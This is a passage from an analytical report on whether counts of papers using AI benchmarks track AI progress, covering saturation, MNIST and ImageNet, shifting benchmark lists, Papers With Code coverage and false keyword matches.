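Benchmarks with more citations tended to be more saturated, but older benchmarks have had longer to collect citations. With age held constant, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 and not significant (p = 0.12). The correlation with saturation was 0.13 for the growth rate of citations and 0.05 for the number of developers' reports that mention the benchmark.

These figures suggest that, among well-known benchmarks of the same age, the number of papers citing a benchmark is a poor indicator of whether it still separates the best models. They don't show how popular benchmarks compare with neglected ones, because all 60 were fairly well known.

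### How records developed before 2022

Akhtar and colleagues worked from a snapshot of each leaderboard. Ott and colleagues had earlier tracked record scores over time on their 3,765 vision and language benchmarks, mostly from before general-purpose language models dominated testing. They looked for common shapes in the record curves, which show the best score so far at each date. They kept only curves with at least five records spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which have several metrics. They then used a type of neural network that groups similar items to sort the curves into three clusters.

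| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons for a flat curve. The technology may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores may have reached the ceiling. The curve looks the same in all three cases, so the 378 curves that flattened early are not all examples of saturation.

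A count of papers helps in interpreting a flat curve. If nobody has reported a result on a benchmark for three years, its flat curve is no evidence that AI systems are stuck. If forty teams have tried and none has beaten the record, either the problem is hard or the scores are at the ceiling, and the level of the best score will often show which. Even then, the 241 curves with late jumps suggest that a new method may still raise scores on a benchmark that looks hopeless.

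#### The life cycle of a benchmark

Ott and colleagues also assigned each benchmark to one of four classes every year:

- A new benchmark has its first result that year.
- An established benchmark with a record has at least one new best result.
- An established benchmark without a record has either no results or only results that fall short of the best.
- A disbanded benchmark has no further results from that year onwards.

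In language processing, researchers created new benchmarks much faster from 2015 to 2018, especially for answering questions, extracting information, and classifying or summarizing text. From 2019, many benchmarks went without a new record. Few were disbanded before 2020. The most were disbanded in 2021, but Ott and colleagues warn that this is partly because their data ended soon afterwards. A benchmark that only had a pause in new results in 2021 would look disbanded.

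The class for established benchmarks without a new record is too broad for comparing scores with counts, because it groups tests that dozens of teams tried and failed to improve on with tests that nobody used that year.

#### Many benchmarks never catch on

Only 1,935 (51%) of the 3,765 benchmarks taken from Papers With Code had results from three or more dates. The true share is probably higher, because the site lacked many published results. Still, many benchmarks seem to fall out of use without coming near saturation.

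A small share of datasets appears in a large share of papers. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. Among language datasets of all ages, the top 10% appeared in as many papers as the rest, and so did the top 5% of computer vision datasets.

Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 neglected ones. The popular datasets had a median of 14 papers, compared with 2 for the neglected ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, but none of the neglected ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the neglected ones. Popular datasets also tended to cover more kinds of task. This was a small exploratory comparison, and good datasets may simply come from well-funded places. But it suggests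 that a benchmark's publication count depends heavily on who released it and how easy it is to use, apart from any progress in AI systems.

### MNIST: more attention after the problem was solved

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows how a publication count can keep rising after a benchmark is solved. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), several methods already had error rates below 1% in the 1990s. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, February 2012) reported an error rate of 0.23%, close to the roughly 0.2% that people achieve. This result came from averaging the predictions of 35 neural networks trained on digits stretched or squeezed to different widths.

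Their system got 23 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong, and for 20 of these the right digit was its second choice. Many of the 23 images showed broken or strange strokes or had the wrong label. An improved system could hardly gain more than a few images, and for a mislabelled digit it would have to give the wrong answer to be marked correct. The best methods since then make about 13 mistakes, so all later work has gained about ten images.

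Cireşan and colleagues list five MNIST results, with error rates from 0.40% down to 0.23%. The index of Akhtar and colleagues is about 0.96 for these results, which means very high saturation. It would be only 0.01 if calculated with the full number of items, because 10,000 images are enough to show that a gap of 17 mistakes is probably more than luck. The methods may well have differed in accuracy, but the difference no longer mattered much for reading digits.

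#### The count kept rising

Tolan and colleagues fitted a trend line to MNIST's share of benchmark documents, which rises from about 3% at the start of the decade they studied to roughly 8% by 2018. More than half of that rise came after the 2012 result. False matches probably don't explain it, since people don't use "MNIST" to mean anything else. Some documents may be about Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, but it only appeared in 2017.

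Other sources also found that MNIST was heavily used. *EMNIST* (2017), which introduced a harder dataset that included letters, called MNIST the most widely known and used dataset in computer vision and neural networks. *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (2020) found that papers commonly used MNIST in every year from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, MNIST had been a standard test for more than twenty years, and according to *Cold Case* (2019), many researchers had complained over the previous decade that it was overused.

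MNIST stayed popular because it was convenient. Its website, as quoted in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), recommended it to people who wanted to try methods on real data "while spending minimal efforts on preprocessing and formatting". A researcher can test a new training algorithm on MNIST first, and if it can't learn to read digits, the code probably has a bug. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes MNIST as now more of a sanity check than a benchmark. The check is useful, but passing it is almost no evidence of AI progress, since methods from the 1990s would pass too.

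This is a problem for Tolan and colleagues' indicator, which treats high intensity as a sign of significant progress. Over the whole period, MNIST's average share was more than twice ImageNet's, so it added more than twice as much to the intensity of any ability that both benchmarks required, presumably including visual processing. Papers that used MNIST digits to test a general learning method therefore counted as research on vision.

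### ImageNet: less attention after the gains

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows the opposite pattern. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104,482 papers from 22 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each paper and extracted details such as its methods, limitations and the datasets used in its experiments. This is better evidence of use than a keyword search, which also catches papers that only mention a dataset, although the researchers acknowledge that the model may have misread some papers.

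The number of papers that used ImageNet peaked in 2022. Xue and colleagues interpret this as a sign of relative saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues note that most new models now score near the ceiling on ImageNet. The number declined even though the total number of papers in the database grew from 16,951 in 2022 to 25,538 in 2024, and the number from the main computer vision conferences grew by about 30%. If fewer papers used ImageNet in 2024 than in 2022, its share of all papers fell by more than a third.

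This count fell at least partly because systems had become so good at the test that researchers had less reason to run it. Many vision researchers turned to models that combine images with text at about the same time, which may also have lowered the count. Those models still recognize objects, so a loss of ability can't explain the decline. Someone who treated the count as a measure of progress would wrongly conclude that AI was getting worse at recognizing objects.

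Xue and colleagues report a similar trend for machine translation, where the number of papers has levelled off or fallen. They take this as a sign of a mature field. Tolan and colleagues had used translation as an example of intense research leading to clear progress, and that progress remains even if people now write fewer papers about it.

#### Rising counts on benchmarks near their ceilings

The same database contains newer cases that look more like MNIST. Since 2023, the number of papers that use MATH, GSM8K and MMLU, three popular tests of language models, has risen sharply. When MATH came out in 2021, the best score was 6.9%. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had scored 99.2% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and four other models had scored above 98%.

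Much of the growth in papers probably accompanied real gains, since scores on these tests were rising quickly for part of that time. The tests also remain useful to people who work with small models, which still have room to improve. But a count of papers includes both those that test the limits of AI and those that check whether a compressed model can still do arithmetic. As the best models approach 100%, more and more of the papers will be checks of this second kind, and the count may still rise.

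#### What this does to an indicator

The invented archive used earlier to calculate research intensities had 60 documents about a photo test, 30 about a reading test and 10 about a driving test. Vision had an intensity of 0.50 when each ability got a benchmark's full count. Suppose AI systems then master the photo test while the other two counts stay the same. The intensity of vision rises to 0.61 if researchers adopt the test as a routine check and write 100 documents about it, but falls to 0.22 if they move on and write only 10, even though the systems see equally well in both cases.

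An analyst with both scores and publication counts could usually tell a solved problem from an abandoned one, but might still not know why a count changed. *Retrospective* (2025) describes a public collection of datasets for predicting which parts of a program contain defects. Researchers were at first reluctant to share such data, but the collection later became a required baseline and eventually what the essay calls "a graveyard of progress". Reviewers kept receiving papers that relied entirely on old datasets, including one from 1981. The essay's author, who had helped build the collection, then changed the policy of the journal *Automated Software Engineering*, which now rejects, without review, papers based on datasets he collected in 2005. If other journals do the same, the number of papers on those datasets will drop, whether or not anyone has become better at predicting defects.

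## What happens to the series when researchers change what they work on?

Researchers who stop using one benchmark usually start using another. The effect on a publication count depends on which benchmarks the analyst includes. An analyst who searches for the same names every year will record the decline in papers using the old benchmark but miss the papers using the new one. An analyst who keeps adding new benchmarks to the search will get a rising count partly because the list has grown.

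### Three series from the same papers

Suppose a field has two benchmarks, A and B, and each paper uses one benchmark. In year 2 researchers release a third, C, and many people switch to it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that use A | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Papers that use B | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Papers that use C | – | 130 | 200 |
| Fixed list (A and B) | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 250 |
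| Chain-linked index | 100 | 70 | 87.5 |

By year 3, the number of papers using the fixed list of benchmarks has fallen by half, while the total is two and a half times what it was in year 1. The chain-linked index compares each year with the one before, using only benchmarks that had papers in both years. Only A and B qualify for the comparison between years 1 and 2, and their papers fall from 100 to 70. All three qualify for the comparison between years 2 and 3, and their papers rise from 200 to 250, or 25%. The index therefore falls from 100 to 70, then rises to 70 × 1.25 = 87.5.

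Statistical offices chain-link price indices because shops keep replacing their goods, and the arrival of an expensive new product shouldn't count as inflation. The method suits papers less well because the index leaves out the 130 papers on C in year 2, even though they are real work. The index is also very sensitive to when a benchmark's first paper appears. If a single paper had used C in year 1, C would have qualified for the first comparison, the number of papers counted would have risen from 101 to 200, and the index would have ended at about 248.

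The fixed list shows whether researchers still use the old tests, the total shows how much benchmark research they publish, and the chain-linked index shows whether tests already in use are gaining or losing users. But none of the three series measures capability, because a paper counts once whatever result it reports. The table would look the same whether the best score on C had risen from 10% to 80% or stayed at 10%.

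The series also don't show why researchers left A. Systems may have mastered it, or its owners may have withdrawn it. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) lists eight leading datasets for face recognition, including two that their owners had recently retracted. A drop in papers on those two wouldn't tell us how well systems recognize faces.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

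Tolan and colleagues applied one list of 328 benchmarks to the years 2008 to 2018. A list for today's language models would become outdated much faster. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) collected the published scores of several model families on 52 benchmarks. At least one family had reached 80% on 27 of them. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. If an analyst had frozen this list at the end of 2023, only two of its benchmarks would still have been below 80% by late 2025.

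Developers also stop reporting old benchmarks. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the technical reports of 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Sixty-one models had a reported score on the 2025 edition of AIME, the mathematics competition, and 56 had one on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Only ten had a reported score on GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic test, and four on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

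Zhu and colleagues also weighted the models, mainly by how often each one beat the others on the remaining benchmarks. Models with a GSM8K score made up 9% of the models but had about 4% of the total weight. Models with a Humanity's Last Exam score made up 48% of the models and had 59% of the weight. So the models that still come with a GSM8K score tend to be weaker.

A benchmark score may be missing for reasons other than saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models do best. It attributes much of this to saturation but warns that a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to make a model look as good as possible.

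The number of conference papers using GSM8K and MMLU was still rising in Xue and colleagues' database, which ends partway through 2025 and so only partly overlaps with the period when leading developers were dropping these tests. Even so, an analyst who counted conference papers would probably have reported growing interest in the tests at about the same time.

#### Ways to keep a list current

One remedy is to update the list of benchmarks regularly. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took every benchmark from the main results tables of five recent release reports, two from American developers and three from Chinese ones, and kept those that appeared in at least two reports. This method keeps the list current but gives developers control over the series. If two of the five switched to a new coding test, the old test could disappear from the list,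 even if hundreds of academics still used it.

Another approach is to keep an old benchmark but end its series early. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) does this in a study of how often new models advance the best scores. It cuts off MMLU, GSM8K and a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BBH at the date of the last advance by any leading developer, because later results are all close to the ceiling. Someone counting papers could do the same to avoid treating routine checks as frontier work. But the cut-off date depends on the scores, so the count would no longer be independent of them.

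### Losing share while gaining papers

In the invented field, the number of papers on B rises from 20 to 30 in year 2, while B's share of all papers falls from 20% to 15%. In year 3, the number stays at 30 and the share falls to 12%. Shares always sum to 100%, so the surge in papers on C lowers the share of everything else.

If papers on a topic grow at a rate g and all papers grow at a rate G, then

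new share = old share × (1 + g) / (1 + G)

B's share in year 2 is 20% × 1.5/2, or 15%. A topic keeps its share only if it grows as fast as the whole field.

AI research has grown so fast that this standard is hard to meet. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, which is growth of about 26% a year. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the true rate is slightly lower. A topic whose paper count doubled every four years would still have lost more than 40% of its share over the decade.

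Some fields are still growing. Researchers submitted 16,092 papers to the main computer vision conference in 2026, 24% more than in 2025 (Computer Vision Foundation, *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI*, 2026). A topic whose submissions grew 15% over the same period would have lost about 7% of its share of the total.

Shares also depend on which benchmarks the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out C, B's share rises from 20% to 43% and then to 60%, because A is the only other benchmark left and researchers are abandoning it. The same 20, 30 and 30 papers can therefore make B appear to be declining or taking over the field.

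The same is true of Tolan and colleagues' shares, so a benchmark's share could rise because it was gaining users or because it was losing them more slowly than the other benchmarks on the list. Publishing the yearly totals alongside the shares would let readers recover the counts and tell these cases apart.

### How many new benchmarks appear each year

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. Submissions nearly doubled in 2024 but grew by only 10% in 2025. The track accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2024, and not every submission introduces a benchmark. NeurIPS found that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of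 a benchmark or other evaluation.

The 2026 figure will not be comparable with earlier ones, because NeurIPS has widened the track, now called "Evaluations & Datasets", to include studies of evaluation methods. Researchers used to submit some of these studies to the main conference, so this change alone could cause a jump in submissions.

Xue and colleagues found that the share of papers on benchmarks and datasets at 22 conferences rose from 10.07% in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025. Multiplying these percentages by the number of papers in their database gives an increase from about 1,700 papers to about 3,300, though the 2025 data were incomplete.

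Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share in *Harder Than the Task*. They used a language model to classify about 66,000 papers from six conferences between 2023 and 2026 by title and abstract, and found that 6,181, or about 9%, had a new benchmark, evaluation dataset or test environment as their main contribution. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the conferences differ and a stricter definition would exclude many papers that Xue and colleagues may have included. But an analyst who combined an early figure from one study with a later figure from the other would get the wrong trend.

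Simpler methods can miss important benchmarks. *QuitoBench* (2026) classifies a paper as a benchmark paper if its title contains a phrase such as "benchmark", "new dataset" or "we introduce". This rule would miss the papers that introduced MMLU (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*) and GSM8K (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). It would also miss the original ImageNet paper, whose title calls ImageNet a "database", although *QuitoBench* cites that title as an example of how prominently researchers name their benchmarks.

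The number of new benchmarks in a field can also fall. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, shows a 307% rise in 2023, an 18% fall in 2024 and a steeper fall in 2025. It interprets the decline as a shift from building tests to refining them. Some of the fall in 2025 may also be because catalogues take time to include recent work.

### Most new benchmarks get little use

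Researchers can concentrate on a few benchmarks even as the number of benchmarks grows. In the *AISafetyBenchExplorer* catalogue, only seven of the 195 benchmarks count as popular. Zhu and colleagues began with 416 benchmarks from the 117 models' reports and had 158 left after merging different versions of the same test and dropping benchmarks with scores for fewer than three models.

Koch and colleagues measured this concentration for 2015 to 2020, using 26,691 papers from Papers With Code in 133 research communities, each of which works on one broad task. They used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. If a community has n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times that papers use dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses, the coefficient is

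G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The researchers then multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if every paper uses the same dataset.

By 2020, the median community had a coefficient of 0.60, the same as A and B in year 1 of the invented example, with 80 papers on one and 20 on the other. After adjusting for each community's size and age, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on how they set up the statistical model.

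Concentration can also fall temporarily while researchers are switching tests. In the invented field, the coefficient drops from 0.60 to 0.50 when C is introduced and people divide their work among three tests, then rises to 0.72 as C becomes dominant.

This concentration makes a fixed list riskier. If most of a community's papers use one or two datasets, the whole series can collapse when researchers replace them. Concentration also gives a few institutions a large influence on the counts. Koch and colleagues traced more than half of 43,140 dataset uses to datasets introduced by twelve institutions. Koch told AIhub that most of these institutions owed their total to one or two datasets each. He added that researchers may choose a well-known dataset over a more suitable one because reviewers and readers will recognize it.

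The study relies on Papers With Code, which matched many papers to datasets by searching for names and had thin coverage before 2015. The data also end in mid-2021, before general-purpose language models became dominant in much of the field. Koch and colleagues believe the papers missing from the database mostly had little impact, which would make their figures reliable for prominent research but less so for the rest.

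#### Old benchmarks with new uses

Researchers can also change what they work on without changing which benchmarks they use. In more than half of the communities that Koch and colleagues studied, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved datasets made for another task. The corresponding figure was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Many used ImageNet, which was designed for recognizing and locating objects.

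Xue and colleagues describe a similar change for COCO, the set of everyday photographs, which researchers now also use widely to test models that combine images with text. Assigning each benchmark a permanent set of abilities, as Tolan and colleagues did, credits this newer work to the old abilities. The number of papers on COCO could stay the same for ten years even if the research in them changed almost completely.

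### Abilities that few prominent benchmarks test

Barres and colleagues asked how many benchmarks test the difficulties of working inside an organization. Their example is a personnel officer who must work out employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and several other people, and some of it is confidential or contradictory.

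They defined six such conditions, including authority, conflicting interests and dependence on other people's work. They selected 522 prominent benchmarks from two public indices, conference papers that received special recognition, and release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They used a language model to assess which conditions each benchmark included, based on its paper or other description, with a quotation supporting every positive answer.

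Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) were described as including any of the six conditions, and about half of those were described as including just one. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two well-known tests built from professional work, were not described as including any, because in both the system works alone with all the materials it needs.

Two of the four authors work for Mercor, an evaluation company that may benefit if developers decide they need new kinds of workplace tests. The lead author also created one of the benchmarks that the paper presents as a good example, which the paper discloses. These interests matter more for the paper's recommendations than for its counts, because it publishes the definitions and instructions that the language model used. When the researchers repeated the labelling for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the labels for claimed conditions agreed, so the model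 was consistent, though it could have made the same mistakes both times.

Only one of the 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 claimed any of the six conditions, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. An analyst who kept to a fixed list of the older benchmarks would find almost no research on organizational work, however much people were doing, while one who used the newer benchmarks would report rapid growth. Barres and colleagues caution that part of the increase comes from the indices, whose recent versions favour tests of AI agents.

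Prominence also matters. Outside the prominent group, the researchers found another 475 benchmark papers with an organizational setting or a game, and most of these did claim at least one of the conditions.

### One model, many benchmarks

Between 2008 and 2018, a paper on a benchmark usually described a system its authors had built for that task, so the number of such papers was a rough but reasonable measure of the effort put into it. General-purpose models have weakened this connection, because one model can now improve results on dozens of benchmarks even though its developers may not have worked on each task separately.

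The change shows in how many benchmarks each document covers. In the main analysis by Koch and colleagues, 26,691 papers used datasets 49,008 times, or about 1.8 times per paper, although the researchers had removed some doubtful matches. The models that Zhu and colleagues studied had results on an average of at least six benchmarks each. That minimum counts 281 results for ten of the 158 benchmarks and only three, the fewest possible, for each of the other 148, so the true average is probably much higher.

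Suppose there are ten language tasks, and 50 papers a year describe systems built for each. A company then releases a general model that beats all of these systems, and most of the specialists move on to other problems. The best score rises on all ten tasks, while the number of papers a year on each falls from 50 to perhaps five. The company may have spent more on the model than the specialists spent on the work in all 500 papers, but the archive contains only one report on it. Someone who relied on the paper count would conclude that work on language had almost stopped.

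General models can also raise counts without any extra work on a task. A researcher who compares 20 existing models on the ten tasks adds a paper to each task's count but hasn't tried to improve performance on any of them.

Papers that test general models on several benchmarks also distort each benchmark's share of mentions. Suppose 90 papers describe systems for benchmark X and ten describe systems for benchmark Y, so their shares are 90% and 10%. If another 100 papers test general models on both, X has 190 mentions and Y has 110. Y's share rises from 10% to 37%, although the number of people trying to solve its task hasn't changed.

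Scores on many benchmarks also now seem to improve together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a model's release date explains about half of the differences between models on the main factor the benchmarks share, so newer models tend to do better across the benchmarks.

Research that improves one ability may appear in the archive under a different topic. While papers on machine translation levelled off, those on reasoning, long documents and training models to follow human preferences each passed 200 a year by 2025, according to Xue and colleagues. Work on handling long documents could well make a model better at translating a novel, but a count of translation papers would not include it. Paper counts also leave out any work that laboratories don't publish.

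An analyst can partly correct the series by separating papers that build a system for a task from papers that only test general models on it. The number of papers that build systems would again be a fair measure of specialized effort. But if that number fell, the analyst still couldn't tell whether researchers had given up on the task or general models had made specialized systems unnecessary.

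## How faithfully do papers and databases record the work being done?

Separating papers that build systems from papers that only test them requires a full list of both, and no archive has one. Research is counted only if someone publishes it, an archive collects it, and a person or a search program links it to the right benchmark. Some work is lost at each step, and a search can also include documents unrelated to the benchmark. There are good reasons to think the size of these errors changes from year to year, which matters because constant errors would distort a trend very little.

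### How much Papers With Code missed

Ott and colleagues used Papers With Code to map benchmark records, so they tested how complete it was. They picked ten language datasets and ten vision datasets at random and used Google Scholar to find the papers that cited each one. With the papers that introduced the datasets, the total was 7,595. The team then read 365 randomly chosen citing papers, looking for results that were the best on the benchmark at the time.

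They report that 14 of the 365 papers (3.84%) contained a record result. If the same share holds for all 7,595 papers, about 291 of them set a record. Papers With Code had record results from 95 papers, about a third of that estimate (32.6%).

It isn't quite clear whether the 14 papers were all missing from Papers With Code. The annotators were told to look for record results that the database lacked, but the write-up describes the 14 simply as papers with new record results, and the calculation is based on that description. If all 14 were missing, the 291 papers would be in addition to the 95 already in the database, making the total 386 and the coverage about 25%.

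Sampling error makes a bigger difference. With 14 papers out of 365, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%. That implies between 175 and 480 record-setting papers and coverage of 20% to 54%, so "about a third" is only a reasonable best guess. The researchers chose their sample size to give a margin of error of five percentage points, which is fine for estimating a share near 50% but is larger than the 3.84% they were trying to measure.

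#### What the gap does to a trend

If a database captures a third of the papers every year, its counts give the correct growth rate, and an analyst can multiply them by three to get the totals. If coverage changes, the growth rate will be wrong. Suppose researchers publish 300 record-setting papers every year, and the database captures 20% of them in the first year and 40% in the last. The recorded count doubles from 60 to 120, even though the number of papers published stays the same.

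Papers With Code covered older work less thoroughly, which probably made growth look faster than it was. Ott and colleagues also found that the number of benchmarks with new results almost stopped growing in 2020, especially in language processing. That slowdown may have been real, but the chart would look the same if people had only become slower to enter new results.

Missing papers distort best scores less than they distort counts. Suppose the best score on a test rises over six years from 60% to 66%, 71%, 75%, 78% and 80%, and the database has only the first and fifth results. Its curve stays flat at 60% for four years and then jumps to 78%. An analyst would mistake steady progress for a long stagnation followed by a sudden breakthrough, and some of the late jumps that Ott and colleagues found could have arisen this way. But the database's best score is correct again in the fifth year,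 because one later result makes up for all the missing ones before it, while the total count of papers stays too low.

For the same reason, the Aggregate State of the Art index, which Douglas and Verstyuk built on this database, is less sensitive to missing records than it appears. A missing record removes one improvement from the index but makes the next one larger.

Ott and colleagues consider the coverage good enough for aggregate analyses, which is fair for questions about the field as a whole. A flat curve on one little-used benchmark is weak evidence, though, because two or three missing papers could change it.

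Even a complete database of results would leave out work for which nobody has built a benchmark. Ott and colleagues describe an earlier study in which they compared the tasks that clinicians wanted AI to take over with the available medical benchmarks. They found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians most urgently needed help with, such as documentation and administrative work.

### Citing a benchmark without running it

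In the same check, Ott and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of the citing papers reported any result on the benchmark, though they don't give the number. The rest presumably cited the dataset as background, as an example of earlier work, or to contrast it with a new dataset.

Most papers that cite a benchmark do not run it. This matters most when the share that do run it changes as the benchmark ages. Suppose 200 papers cite a new benchmark in its first year and half of them run it. Five years later the benchmark is famous, and 500 papers cite it in a year, but only 15% of them run it. Annual citations have grown to two and a half times their first-year level, while the number of papers that run the benchmark has fallen from 100 to 75.

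Citation counts can also understate how often a test is used. Some researchers run a well-known test without citing the paper that introduced it, and a paper that reports only an average over a suite of tests may not name the individual tests.

Searching an archive for names, as Tolan and colleagues did with AITopics, brings in still more documents. Some names on their list also belong to organizations. "Netflix", which presumably stands for the film-rating data from the company's prize contest, has 2.1% of the hits. "Caltech", which is both a family of image datasets and a university named on its researchers' papers, also has 2.1%. "Wikipedia" has 5.3%, almost twice the share of ImageNet, but people who write about AI have many reasons to mention Wikipedia besides testing a system on it.

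### Did the word "go" inflate the count for Go?

Go accounts for 17.3% of the AITopics hits, and its name is also one of the most common verbs in English. Without the search terms, there is no direct proof that the search picked up the verb, but the shares of other benchmarks give a good idea of how the search worked.

Release dates provide the best test, because a benchmark can't have genuine hits before it exists. The shares are averages over 2008 to 2018. GLUE, a test of language understanding released in 2018, has an average share of 0.30%. If all its hits were genuine, they would all date from 2018, and its share that year would be about 3.3% (0.30% × 11). SQuAD, a reading test that was far better established by then, stayed well below 1% in every year, so it is more likely that the search for GLUE found documents about the adhesive.

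RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams, is an even clearer case. It came out in 2017 and has an average share of 1.9%. If the hits were genuine, it would have needed about 10.7% of the total in both 2017 and 2018, more than MNIST at its peak. Documents about races, or about race, would explain the figure much more easily.

Ordinary words do suspiciously well all over the list:

| Entry | Average share of hits | Entry for comparison | Average share of hits |
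|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.72% | ILSVRC (the ImageNet contest) | 0.61% |
| spider | 0.28% | WikiSQL | 0.005% |
| Cats and Dogs | 0.15% | SQuAD | 0.08% |
| Go | 17.3% | Shogi | 0.03% |

Spider appears to be a 2018 collection of questions for testing whether systems can write database queries, and WikiSQL is a slightly older collection for the same purpose. There is no obvious reason for Spider to have fifty times as many hits as WikiSQL. The comparison between Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, is less decisive because AI researchers have always paid more attention to Go, but a ratio of almost 600 to 1 is still hard to believe.

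Go's share also changed over time more like that of a common word than that of a research topic. In the earlier paper by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, a straight-line trend explains 91% of the year-to-year variation in the share of the CIFAR image sets, which researchers adopted rapidly over the decade. A straight-line trend explains only 20% of the variation in Go's share, and its slight downward slope could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

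All of this makes it very likely that false matches inflated the 17.3% figure for Go. Some of that 17.3% must be real, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

False matches for one benchmark also distort the shares of all the others, because the shares add up to 100%. If every hit for Go were false, removing them would raise each of the other shares by about a fifth. Go, DRIVE, RACE, an entry called OCCLUSION, and two collections of reviews with the short names MR and CR together account for a third of all hits. Since Tolan and colleagues hold that games such as Go require planning, false matches for Go would also overstate how much researchers worked on planning.

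Some of this would be easy to fix. An analyst can require a second term near the benchmark's name, such as "board game" near "Go", or read 50 random hits for each benchmark and reduce the count by the share that are false. For 328 benchmarks, that means reading 16,400 documents, which is now a modest job for a language model.

### Results with unclear labels

A result in a database still needs a label for what the number measures. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined Papers With Code as of June 2020, when it held 32,209 results on 2,298 datasets, taken from 3,867 papers.

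The people who entered these results used 812 different names for metrics, which Blagec and colleagues reduced by hand to 187 distinct metrics. One of these, the F1 score, appeared under 63 names, including "F-Measure" and "H-Mean". Another 271 entries, such as "All" or "Test", didn't identify a metric, and in some cases even the original paper didn't make clear what its authors had measured.

Inconsistent metric names can split a benchmark's series of best scores. If the first ten results on a test are filed under "F1" and the next ten under "F-Measure", a program that reads the database will treat them as two leaderboards with ten results each. The first result on the second leaderboard will look like the start of a new benchmark, even if it was a large improvement on the earlier results. In their later copy of the data, Ott and colleagues also found 87 metrics for which higher scores were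 marked as better on some benchmarks and lower scores on others. They had to correct these by hand, since a program with the wrong direction would take the worst result as the best.

Sometimes the name is right but too vague. Blagec and colleagues cite work showing that researchers use two formulas for what they all call "macro F1". The F1 score combines precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the true positives that it finds:

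F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a test with several categories, some researchers calculate F1 for each category and average the results. Others average precision and recall across the categories first, then calculate F1 from those averages. Suppose a system has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 on one of two categories, and the reverse on the other. The first method gives 0.33 and the second gives 0.60 for the same answers. Two papers could report these figures a year apart, and the database would show a large improvement.

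Papers With Code also listed only one metric for 77.2% of its datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of the datasets, and it was the only one listed for 83.1% of those.

Accuracy can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a system that never reports a tumour is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%. A second system that finds 40 of the 50 tumours and raises 60 false alarms is right 930 times, an accuracy of 93%. A leaderboard that ranks systems by accuracy would put the first system on top, although it is useless for finding tumours. The F1 score is 0 for the first system and 0.53 for the second.

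Databases could have avoided this by recording more than one metric for each result, except where the papers reported only one.

### The closure and revival of Papers With Code

The closure of Papers With Code did more damage than any of these faults to anyone keeping a long data series. Meta, which owned the site, retired it around 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. CodeSOTA has a competing service to promote, but the basic facts are not in dispute. The live leaderboards and the interface that other programs used to fetch the data both went offline.

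The old Papers with Code records survive in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which holds the evaluation tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Coursera notes that the records were available under an open licence, so others could copy them. Historians of the field have therefore lost very little, but anyone who wanted to extend a chart to 2026 had no source that continued on the same terms.

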